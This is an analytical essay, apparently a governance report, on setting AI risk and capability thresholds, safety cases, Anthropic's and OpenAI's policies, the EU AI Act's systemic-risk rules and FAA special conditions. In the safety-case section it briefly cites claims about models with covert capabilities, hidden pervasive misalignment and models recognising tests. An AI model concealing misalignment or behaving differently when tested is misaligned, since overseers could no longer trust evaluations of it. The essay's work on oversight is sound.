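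The developer must also decide when and where harm counts. A limit on harm within 12 months suits a company's annual planning, but it would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to build. If the threshold covers only the risk that AI adds, Koessler and colleagues advise stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means many more deaths than the same percentage rise in deaths from sharks.

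Regulators in other industries have set threshold levels in three ways: by looking at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, by copying other industries, or by weighing costs against benefits. Copying gives little guidance because the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. Weighing costs against benefits is also hard. Maritime regulators borrowed a ratio of benefits to deaths from aviation and estimated the benefits from company revenue, but a developer's revenue might never include much of the value of a scientific discovery made with AI.

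The second step is to build a risk model, which traces the paths from a capability to a harm. Koessler and colleagues think that developers will at first have to focus on a few important scenarios. A tailored threshold has an advantage here because the evaluator can focus on the paths that the new system changes.

In the third step, the developer uses the model to find the capability at which the risk becomes unacceptable. Evidence comes from near misses, small-scale harms, past trends and sensitivity analysis, which means varying one assumption at a time to see how much the result changes. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, for instance when criminals have no access to the AI system or when defences have improved.

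### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 200 attempts a year at a certain kind of cyberattack, that 1 per cent succeed, and that each success does $50 million of harm. The expected harm without the new system is

200 × 0.01 × $50 million = $100 million a year

The developer has decided that a new system may add at most another $100 million, so the total must not exceed $200 million. If the system makes each attempt more likely to succeed but changes nothing else, the highest acceptable success rate is

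$200 million / (200 × $50 million) = 0.02

The developer can therefore accept a system that raises the success rate to 2 per cent. Now suppose that the system also saves criminals so much work that they make 400 attempts. The highest acceptable success rate becomes

$200 million / (400 × $50 million) = 0.01

Criminals already achieve this rate. The extra attempts use up the whole allowance, so the system must not raise their success rate at all.

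| What the system changes | Attempts a year | Harm per success | Highest acceptable success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate only | 200 | $50 million | 2% |
| Success rate and number of attempts | 400 | $50 million | 1% |
| Success rate, number of attempts and harm per success | 400 | $100 million | 0.5% |

In the last row the limit is below the present success rate, so the developer could not release the system without safeguards, even if it made no attack more likely to succeed. The same risk threshold has produced three different capability thresholds. A developer who copied the 2 per cent limit from the first system to the third would accept $700 million of added harm a year.

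A developer cannot measure a system's real-world success rate before release, so she needs to know how it relates to a test score. Suppose that each point on a hacking test raises the success rate by 0.025 percentage points. The first system then reaches its limit at a score of 40. But if the true figure is 0.05 percentage points, a system with that score would succeed in 3 per cent of attempts and add $200 million, twice what the developer meant to allow. Almost all of the difficulty lies in working out how test scores relate to success rates and predicting how criminals will respond.

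### Why the estimate should inform the decision without determining it

Koessler and colleagues do not want developers to follow such a calculation automatically. AI has caused few large incidents, so the estimates depend heavily on modelling and expert judgement, which are least reliable for rare disasters and for dangers nobody has thought of. The relevant facts are also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about attackers and weaknesses in a country's defences. If developers had to follow the calculation strictly, an error in any of these inputs would directly affect the decision to release or withhold a model.

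They suggest softer consequences if an estimate exceeds the risk threshold. The company might have to inform its board or a regulator, who could have the power to stop the release, or run more thorough tests, perhaps with outside evaluators. When setting a capability threshold, a developer should weigh the estimate alongside expert opinion and principles of safe design, such as having several independent safeguards.

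Estimating the risk is still useful because it puts cyberattacks and biological weapons on the same scale, so a company can see whether it is being much stricter about one than the other. Setting a limit beforehand also makes it harder to ignore an alarming estimate. And a risk threshold can serve as a second check if a capability threshold is badly placed or out of date, which is more likely with a novel system.

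One part of the proposal seems too generous to developers. Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, if the capability has substantial benefits or if there are good reasons to distrust the estimates. There are currently good reasons to distrust nearly all such estimates. A more cautious rule would let developers use a doubtful estimate to tighten a threshold but not to loosen it, though developers who followed it would sometimes withhold a useful model because of a mistaken estimate.

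### Updating the estimate with Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues looked for a way to use uncertain evidence without treating it as exact. They found that the cyber thresholds in companies' frameworks typically had little connection to specific accounts of how attacks happen. They propose building thresholds with Bayesian networks, which risk managers already use in other fields.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows from each fact to those it influences. The analyst gives each fact a probability that depends on the facts pointing to it. When new evidence arrives, she updates the probabilities throughout the network.

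A very small network, again with invented numbers, shows how this works. Suppose experts think there is a 30 per cent chance that a new model greatly helps criminals to choose and deceive their targets. If it does, 4 per cent of attacks will succeed, and otherwise 1 per cent. The expected success rate is

0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 1% = 1.9%

This is just inside the 2 per cent limit. The developer then asks a team of testers to try the model. The test comes out positive 80 per cent of the time for models that do help greatly, and 20 per cent of the time for models that do not. If the result is positive, the chance that the model helps greatly becomes

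(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

If the test result is positive, the expected success rate rises to about 2.9 per cent, which is over the limit. If it is negative, the chance falls to about 10 per cent and the expected success rate to 1.3 per cent. The result counts as evidence of a certain strength, whereas under an ordinary pass mark it would be conclusive. The estimate can also change with the evidence while the limit stays fixed.

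The researchers apply the approach to phishing and break the problem into measurable variables. They draw the probabilities from benchmarks, red teaming (in which testers act as attackers) and other evaluations. They do not propose a definitive threshold and acknowledge that the method has important limitations. For novel hazards, the main one is that a network contains only the facts its builders thought to include. If nobody had drawn an arrow from the model to the number of attempts, updating the network would not have revealed that attempts had doubled.

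### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that covers a system in a given context, and it requires the developer to defend the risk model as well as the result. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries were already using safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

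The developer starts from a main claim, such as that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. A section of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* uses eight such claims to assess whether the company's models might pursue harmful goals of their own. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the third is that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that shows up everywhere in a model's behaviour. The limitations listed include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

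The seventh claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is especially relevant to novel hazards. A developer who works through a checklist never has to argue that the list is complete. If she claims that it is, a critic can respond by naming a threat she left out.

But a safety case still needs a limit on risk, because its conclusion is that the system is *acceptably* safe. Anthropic's sixth claim is that catastrophic harm from this unnoticed, pervasive kind of misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose a model with this fault would always attempt a catastrophe. If "very unlikely" means a 1 per cent chance of the fault and "somewhat likely" means a 60 per cent chance of mitigation, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.4 per cent. If they mean 0.01 per cent and 90 per cent, the chance is 0.001 per cent, 400 times smaller. Readers who accept the whole argument could therefore still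 disagree about whether to release the model.

OpenAI turned to safety cases after the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because more capable models behave in more complex and unexpected ways. In November, OpenAI said its new requirements, including safety cases, were slowing releases.

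卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure. The safety case must cover the training that shapes the model's behaviour, the barriers that contain the model and how it is monitored. Another member of staff then looks for flaws and independently assesses the risk in a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run alone. If someone finds a problem that may invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

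This addresses the weakness the July attack exposed, since staff have to argue that a model is safe to train instead of assuming it is too weak to need monitoring. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure the plan would be enough but thought OpenAI would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if it carried out the plan in full. OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines in September, and everyone with a veto works for the company.

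### Anthropic's change of approach

Anthropic had begun to rely on written arguments before it changed its policy. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work, much as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

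Two weeks later the company extended this approach to all of its thresholds. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has a table of dangerous capabilities, but instead of listing controls for each, it calls for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. The evidence needed depends on the case. An argument that a model will not commit sabotage may at first be simple, relying on what the model cannot do. As models become more capable, the developer will probably have to show that it restricts and monitors them, and that they lack the tendency to deceive. Anthropic explained that it could not yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would be enough. It also acknowledged that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

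Anthropic publishes its arguments in Risk Reports every three to six months. In each report, it must explain how it chose which catastrophic threats to assess, what evidence it has about each threat, how much risk remains after safeguards, and why it believes the benefits justify that risk. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals for improving the safeguards.

Critics object that very little of this binds the company. GovAI notes that Anthropic said missing the Roadmap's goals would "reflect poorly" on it, but also that the goals are not hard commitments. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He argued that a policy built on flexible arguments, which the company can rewrite at any time, depends on trust. In a companion post with the same main title, he added that people had relied on the promises Anthropic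 dropped, and that breaking them would make it harder for developers and governments to cooperate in future.

If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors in building a model that could dramatically speed up research, it must still delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make strong arguments of their own, it must match their overall safety or wait. It must also obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that covers such a model and leaves out information a safety researcher would consider important. But Anthropic decides whether these conditions apply, and its duty to delay as the leader ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The duty to obtain a review may not have begun, since Zinner reports that when the company decided in November that it had met its threshold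 for automated research, it based that decision on future models.

Anthropic's main reply is that stopping alone could leave the world less safe if other developers carried on. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite gave another reason, that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He also thought it had been too easy to believe that Anthropic was committing to pause regardless of what others did. According to thezvi, Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes, thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. In April the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate.

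The concern about distorted work is a good reason to stop prescribing controls in advance, because a team that has to install a listed safeguard may have less time for a better one invented after the company wrote the list. It does not justify giving up a firm rule about what happens if the argument for safety fails. Anthropic stopped prescribing controls and gave up the firm rule in the same document, and the critics object mainly to the loss of the rule. The earlier version 2.2 shows that the two changes can be separated, because it left the choice of evidence open but kept the burden of proof on the company. Freedom to pause does not replace such a rule, since a company without any policy is also free to pause.

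### Thresholds chosen after the results

Writing a threshold before testing keeps a developer from fitting it to the result, but evaluators often discover novel hazards during testing, so they have already seen some of the evidence when they start to write. They can still take the acceptable level of harm from a limit the company set earlier, write down the new test and its pass mark, and then collect fresh results. If they already know which tests the model does well on, an outsider should choose the test.

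Later revisions raise a similar problem, because a reader comparing two reports needs to know whether the risk has changed or only the way of measuring it. Anthropic's August report, for example, lists changes to two thresholds since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The company changed the weapons threshold in May so that it would follow the danger more closely. A developer could show whether the risk itself has changed by assessing its models against both the old and the new wording for one round of reports.

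### Weak data

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies and regulators collect data on near misses and small-scale harms, which are much more common than disasters. Until those records exist, the evaluator can use the more cautious end of her range. If she cannot tell whether a system will leave attempts at 200 a year or double them to 400, she would set the limit at a success rate of 1 per cent. A system that attracts no new attackers would then have to meet a limit twice as strict as necessary.

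### Self-interest

A fixed risk threshold gives a company less room to argue that a high risk is acceptable, and therefore more reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among several people. For a biological attack, one assessor might judge only how much a model helps with the idea, another how much it helps with obtaining the material, and others the later stages up to release. None of them would then be directly responsible for the final figure. This makes deliberate manipulation harder, but does little about a bias that they all share. If five assessors each estimate a probability 20 per cent too low, the combined figure is about a third of what it should be:

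0.8⁵ = 0.33

The other remedy is to bring in outsiders. Anthropic's policy calls for reviewers who have no financial interest in the company and whose income and reputation do not depend entirely on working with such companies. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that in October Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access like that of its own employees, except to some information such as the design of its models. OpenAI ran a trial with researchers from METR and Redwood Research, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Outsiders who can see the evidence but cannot publish all of it may still persuade the company, but the public has to take more of their conclusions on trust.

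Employees may notice a hazard before outsiders do. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that, months before the July attack, two employees e-mailed OpenAI's executives to say that the newest models were not being properly monitored during tests. The executives ignored them, and a summary published with the article attributes this to release deadlines. Under the September guidelines, the training team would have to answer such a warning if it appeared in the dissenting report. That is an improvement, although the report's author would still depend on the company for a job.

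## Fixed triggers combined with case-by-case review

In OpenAI's procedure, everyone with the power to stop a training run works for the company. A regulator can instead write one rule for all cases and keep the power to go beyond it in unusual cases. The European Union does this for general-purpose AI models, and the United States has done it for aircraft since the 1960s.

### The AI Act's presumption

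The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act imposed its main duties on AI systems with listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use to list. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI risk management standards have a similar limitation because their drafters had narrower systems in mind.

The final Act keeps the list of uses and adds rules for models that pose "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators presume that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Compute is only evidence of capability, so a model trained with less still belongs in the class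 if tests show that it is capable enough.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider (the Act's term for a company that puts a model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The law firm Freshfields notes that this may mean notifying before training ends. The provider can argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the class.

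Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, confirms that the burden of proof is on the provider. Both firms say the provider must show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, whereas the Act refers to the model's risks. The difference matters to a company with a very capable model and good safeguards, because it could plausibly argue that the model's risks are low but not that its capabilities are.

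The Commission can also designate a model as part of the class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities, considering the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which the Commission can amend. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

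The Commission does not seem to have announced any designation or successful rebuttal yet. Its power to enforce these rules began only on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about the safety and security of advanced models. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

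The Commission may also be giving less attention to the case-by-case half of the scheme. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises press coverage of an internal note, reports that the Commission made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year but lowered the priority of the criteria for systemic risk.

### Compute as a filter

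Compute is only loosely related to harm. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe a chain with three links. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors on its training task, fewer errors tend to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correlation at each link is 0.8 and that nothing else connects these quantities. In a simple linear model, the correlation between compute and risk is then

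0.8³ = 0.51

and compute accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. Heim and Koessler therefore want a compute threshold to trigger only notification, testing and perhaps a few precautions that the developer can later drop.

Compute suits the more limited job of selecting models, partly because the company that supplies the computers can check it without seeing the model's design. It is also hard to cheat, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. An Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching the EU's threshold therefore takes

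10^25 / (1.9 × 10^20) ≈ 53,000

weeks of chip time. Heim and Koessler put the cost at about $7 million, assuming rather low rental prices, which is more than most small companies and university researchers can spend on one model. EU law uses a similar filter for online platforms, which must assess their systemic risks if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

The filter's main weakness is that it misses some models. Improvements made after the main training run can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. When Heim and Koessler wrote, fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent of the main run's compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^24 operations and then improves it by the equivalent of a tenfold increase. The model performs like one trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU's threshold, but its recorded total is barely above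 2 × 10^24.

The Act's preamble counts the compute used for such improvements, though including it would make almost no difference here. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving it out because they considered it impractical to measure. That advice looks weaker now that developers do large reinforcement learning runs, which may use a much bigger share of total compute.

The legal test of high-impact capabilities still applies to a model below the compute threshold. But its provider has little reason to look for those capabilities, so in practice much depends on whether the Commission hears about the model.

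### The Code's own risks and limits

Once a model is in the class, its provider must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The provider can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that it has done so. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act, so a regulator can still consider other evidence.

Signatories must always assess the Code's four specified risks. To find others, a provider lists the risks that its model might pose, analyses their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic. It must consider serious incidents and near misses involving its own and similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific panel. For each systemic risk, it then writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. Some tests must be open-ended so that they can reveal unexpected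 behaviour. However, the Code includes these tests in the analysis of risks the provider has already identified, which is a late stage for discovering new ones.

When enforcement began, the Commission named threats to fundamental rights as a main risk alongside the four specified in the Code, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A provider that assessed only those four would therefore omit a risk the regulator had publicly named.

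Providers write their own acceptance criteria. The Code requires capability tiers only for the specified risks. For other risks, providers may use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable. For example, a company worried about sycophancy could limit how often its model endorses a harmful plan, which is a tendency rather than a capability.

The provider must apply its criteria with a safety margin to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that understate what a model can do, and safeguards that users get around. Suppose a tier begins at a score of 40 on a test, and better prompting has raised earlier models' scores by up to 25 per cent after release. A careful provider would treat the tier as reached at a score of 32, because 32 × 1.25 = 40. A provider that allowed for only 5 per cent could wait until 38. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives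 no figure.

A provider that cannot make a risk acceptable may have to restrict or withdraw the model. If it proceeds, it must give the AI Office a detailed justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This requirement is useful for novel systems. If a company's justification assumed that only experts could mount complex cyberattacks, the company would have to state that assumption, and others could check whether it was still true.

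### Special conditions for aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, has a much longer set of standing rules than any AI regulator, and it can add to them for a single design. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 21.16 Special conditions*, it does so if it finds that the rules lack adequate or appropriate safety standards because of a "novel or unusual design feature". The added standards must be those the FAA considers necessary to match the existing rules' level of safety. *Sec. 11.19 What is a special condition?*, in the same code, defines a special condition as a regulation that applies to a particular design.

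The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 21.17 Designation of applicable regulations* requires the applicant to show that the design meets both the standing rules and the special conditions. If a design fails to meet a standing rule, the applicant can compensate with other features that provide equivalent safety. Another section of the Code requires the FAA to find that no feature or characteristic makes the aircraft unsafe for its category, so the FAA can refuse an aircraft that meets every written standard.

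The Boeing 787 is a well-known example. Boeing wanted to use rechargeable lithium-ion batteries, which can overheat uncontrollably and catch fire, but the FAA had written its battery rules for older types. In 2007 the FAA issued special conditions that, among other things, required the design to prevent self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature. In January 2013 a battery caught fire on a parked 787 in Boston. Nine days later another overheated on a flight in Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. The FAA grounded the US fleet until Boeing had redesigned the battery and put it in a steel enclosure.

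The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Boston fire, faulted Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit inside a battery cell, and the FAA for missing this during certification. The FAA had recognised that the batteries were novel, identified the right hazard and written a strict condition for it, but then accepted inadequate evidence that the design met the condition.

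The requirement of equivalent safety keeps the accepted level of risk the same for every aircraft and tailors only the standards for achieving it. That works because aviation has an established level of safety to match. An AI regulator could not yet copy this part of the rule, since providers choose their own levels of acceptable risk.

### Five design choices

The EU's classification of models, its Code of Practice and the FAA's special conditions all combine general rules with case-by-case judgement, but they differ in how far that judgement can go.

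| Choice | AI Act's classification | Code of Practice | Special conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can case-by-case review only tighten the result? | No: designation tightens it, but rebuttal loosens it | Providers can add risks but not drop the specified ones; they set their own limits | It adds standards, to keep overall safety equivalent |
| Who can start it? | The Commission (designation) or the provider (rebuttal) | The provider | The FAA |
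| Who bears the burden of proof? | The provider in a rebuttal, the Commission in a designation | The provider | The FAA must find the rules inadequate; the applicant must then show compliance |
| Is the tailored threshold fixed before testing? | The criteria are, but the Commission weighs them case by case | Not always | Before the applicant can show compliance |
| Does it later join the standard list? | Only if the Commission amends the rules | Only in the provider's own framework | Not automatically |

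The Code is least satisfactory on timing. A signatory must confirm its framework, including its acceptance criteria, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. By then the signatory may have finished most of its tests. It can also update the framework later if it explains the change in a changelog and gives the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days. A company could therefore relax a limit after a bad result, although the regulator could see the change.

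None of the three schemes automatically turns a tailored threshold into a general one. This makes some sense, because a standard written for one unusual case may be wrong for the next. But if a feature becomes common and the regulator never writes a general rule for it, each company has to negotiate its own standard, and later standards may be weaker. The FAA can write a new general rule through its ordinary procedure, and the Commission can amend both the compute threshold and Annex XIII.

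### An unlisted hazard

A model might encourage users to act on reckless plans, as the GPT-4o update did, without anyone having listed this as a risk. If its training took less than 10^25 operations, the AI Act's presumption would not apply, and the Commission could designate it only by finding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A model with modest capabilities and hundreds of millions of users might qualify because of its impact, but one with a few thousand users almost certainly would not, even if it harmed them severely.

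If training the model took more than 10^25 operations, the Code would require a signatory to look for systemic risks beyond those on the Code's list. Testers' feeling that something was wrong would count as relevant information about the model. The provider would still decide whether the problem was serious enough to be systemic, and outsiders might not learn how it decided. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds limited visibility into how providers escalate and respond to new findings, even about biological risks, which are on the list.

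The FAA's rule handles this kind of hazard best because novelty triggers the review. The FAA can start a review without evidence of harm if it finds a design feature for which the existing rules have no adequate standard. In federal environmental review, the 1978 factor for "unique or unknown risks" had a similar effect until the Council on Environmental Quality dropped it.

The Code contains part of such a trigger. It requires a provider to describe, in its report to the AI Office, the model's design, capabilities and tendencies, and how they differ from those of the provider's other models. The Code imposes no extra duty when a model differs, but the AI Office could ask which criterion covers each difference.

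This would work less well for AI than for aircraft. Engineers choose an aircraft's novel features and put them in the plans, but a model's novel behaviour may emerge only during testing or after release. The Code therefore also requires providers to monitor their models on the market and to give independent evaluators free access to them. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German trade press article, reports that the AI Office discussed this duty with signatories in July 2026. The office explained that data on how people use a model can help assess its risks.

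### A developer who wants a lenient result

A developer who wants to avoid scrutiny under the compute presumption has few options besides training a smaller model or relying more on improvements made after training. Trying to rebut the presumption is unlikely to succeed, since the developer has to convince the Commission that its case is exceptional. A designated provider must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider.

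Under the Code, such a developer has more opportunities because it writes the acceptance criteria, chooses the safety margin and carries out most of the tests. GovAI notes that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, and that differences in methods and baselines make their results hard to compare. The AI Office may therefore struggle to tell whether a good result reflects a safe model or a weak test. A common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it would help.

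According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office told signatories that they may rely on clauses about marginal risk only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. If the office enforces this position, providers should find it harder to excuse a dangerous capability by pointing to their rivals' models.

An aircraft manufacturer has less room to choose a lenient threshold because the FAA writes the special conditions. It might still argue that its design is not novel, or present its evidence too favourably. The 787's batteries show that a regulator that writes a good threshold also needs the expertise to check whether the design meets it. The AI Office would find this hard because it has to assess models that their own developers do not fully understand.

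### Whether an override brings discretion back

People who favour fixed rules can object that any override restores the discretion those rules were meant to remove, because a developer that cannot change the threshold will claim that its case is special. This is a good objection to overrides that can relax the result at the developer's request. The AI Act's rebuttal procedure is one such override, and it stays narrow only as long as the Commission insists on strong evidence.

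The objection is much weaker against an override that can only tighten the result. Someone who misuses it can delay a harmless model but cannot get a dangerous one released, and every developer must still meet the fixed threshold. The drawback is false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 models pass a fixed threshold and two of them have a serious unlisted hazard. If the override stops one of those two and five of the 98 harmless models, five of its six uses are mistaken. That may be acceptable if each use means an extra month of testing, but it would be hard to defend if each meant a permanent ban. An override that only selects a model for review can therefore be justified by weaker evidence than one that blocks its release.

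Regulators can also misuse the power to tighten a result. Help Net Security describes a tense relationship between the Commission and the large US AI companies, and a designation could look like part of that dispute. The Act offers some protection by tying designation to written criteria and allowing the provider to ask for a reassessment after six months, though the company may have replaced the model by then.

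The amount of discretion an override restores also depends on what the decision-maker can change. The FAA can choose new standards for a battery, but it has to aim for the safety level that its other rules already provide. Others can criticise its choice by showing that the aircraft is less safe than existing ones. Under the Code, a provider can choose both the test and the level of risk it will accept, so a critic first has to persuade the provider that the level is wrong.

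An override can also fail because nobody uses it. Designation works only if the Commission notices a model that its provider has not reported, and the scientific panel can alert the Commission but cannot compel it to act. In California, anyone with substantial evidence can force an agency to look beyond its thresholds. The EU could move closer to this by giving independent evaluators the right to a written answer from the AI Office when they present evidence of an unlisted hazard. The office would keep the final decision but would have to explain any decision not to act.
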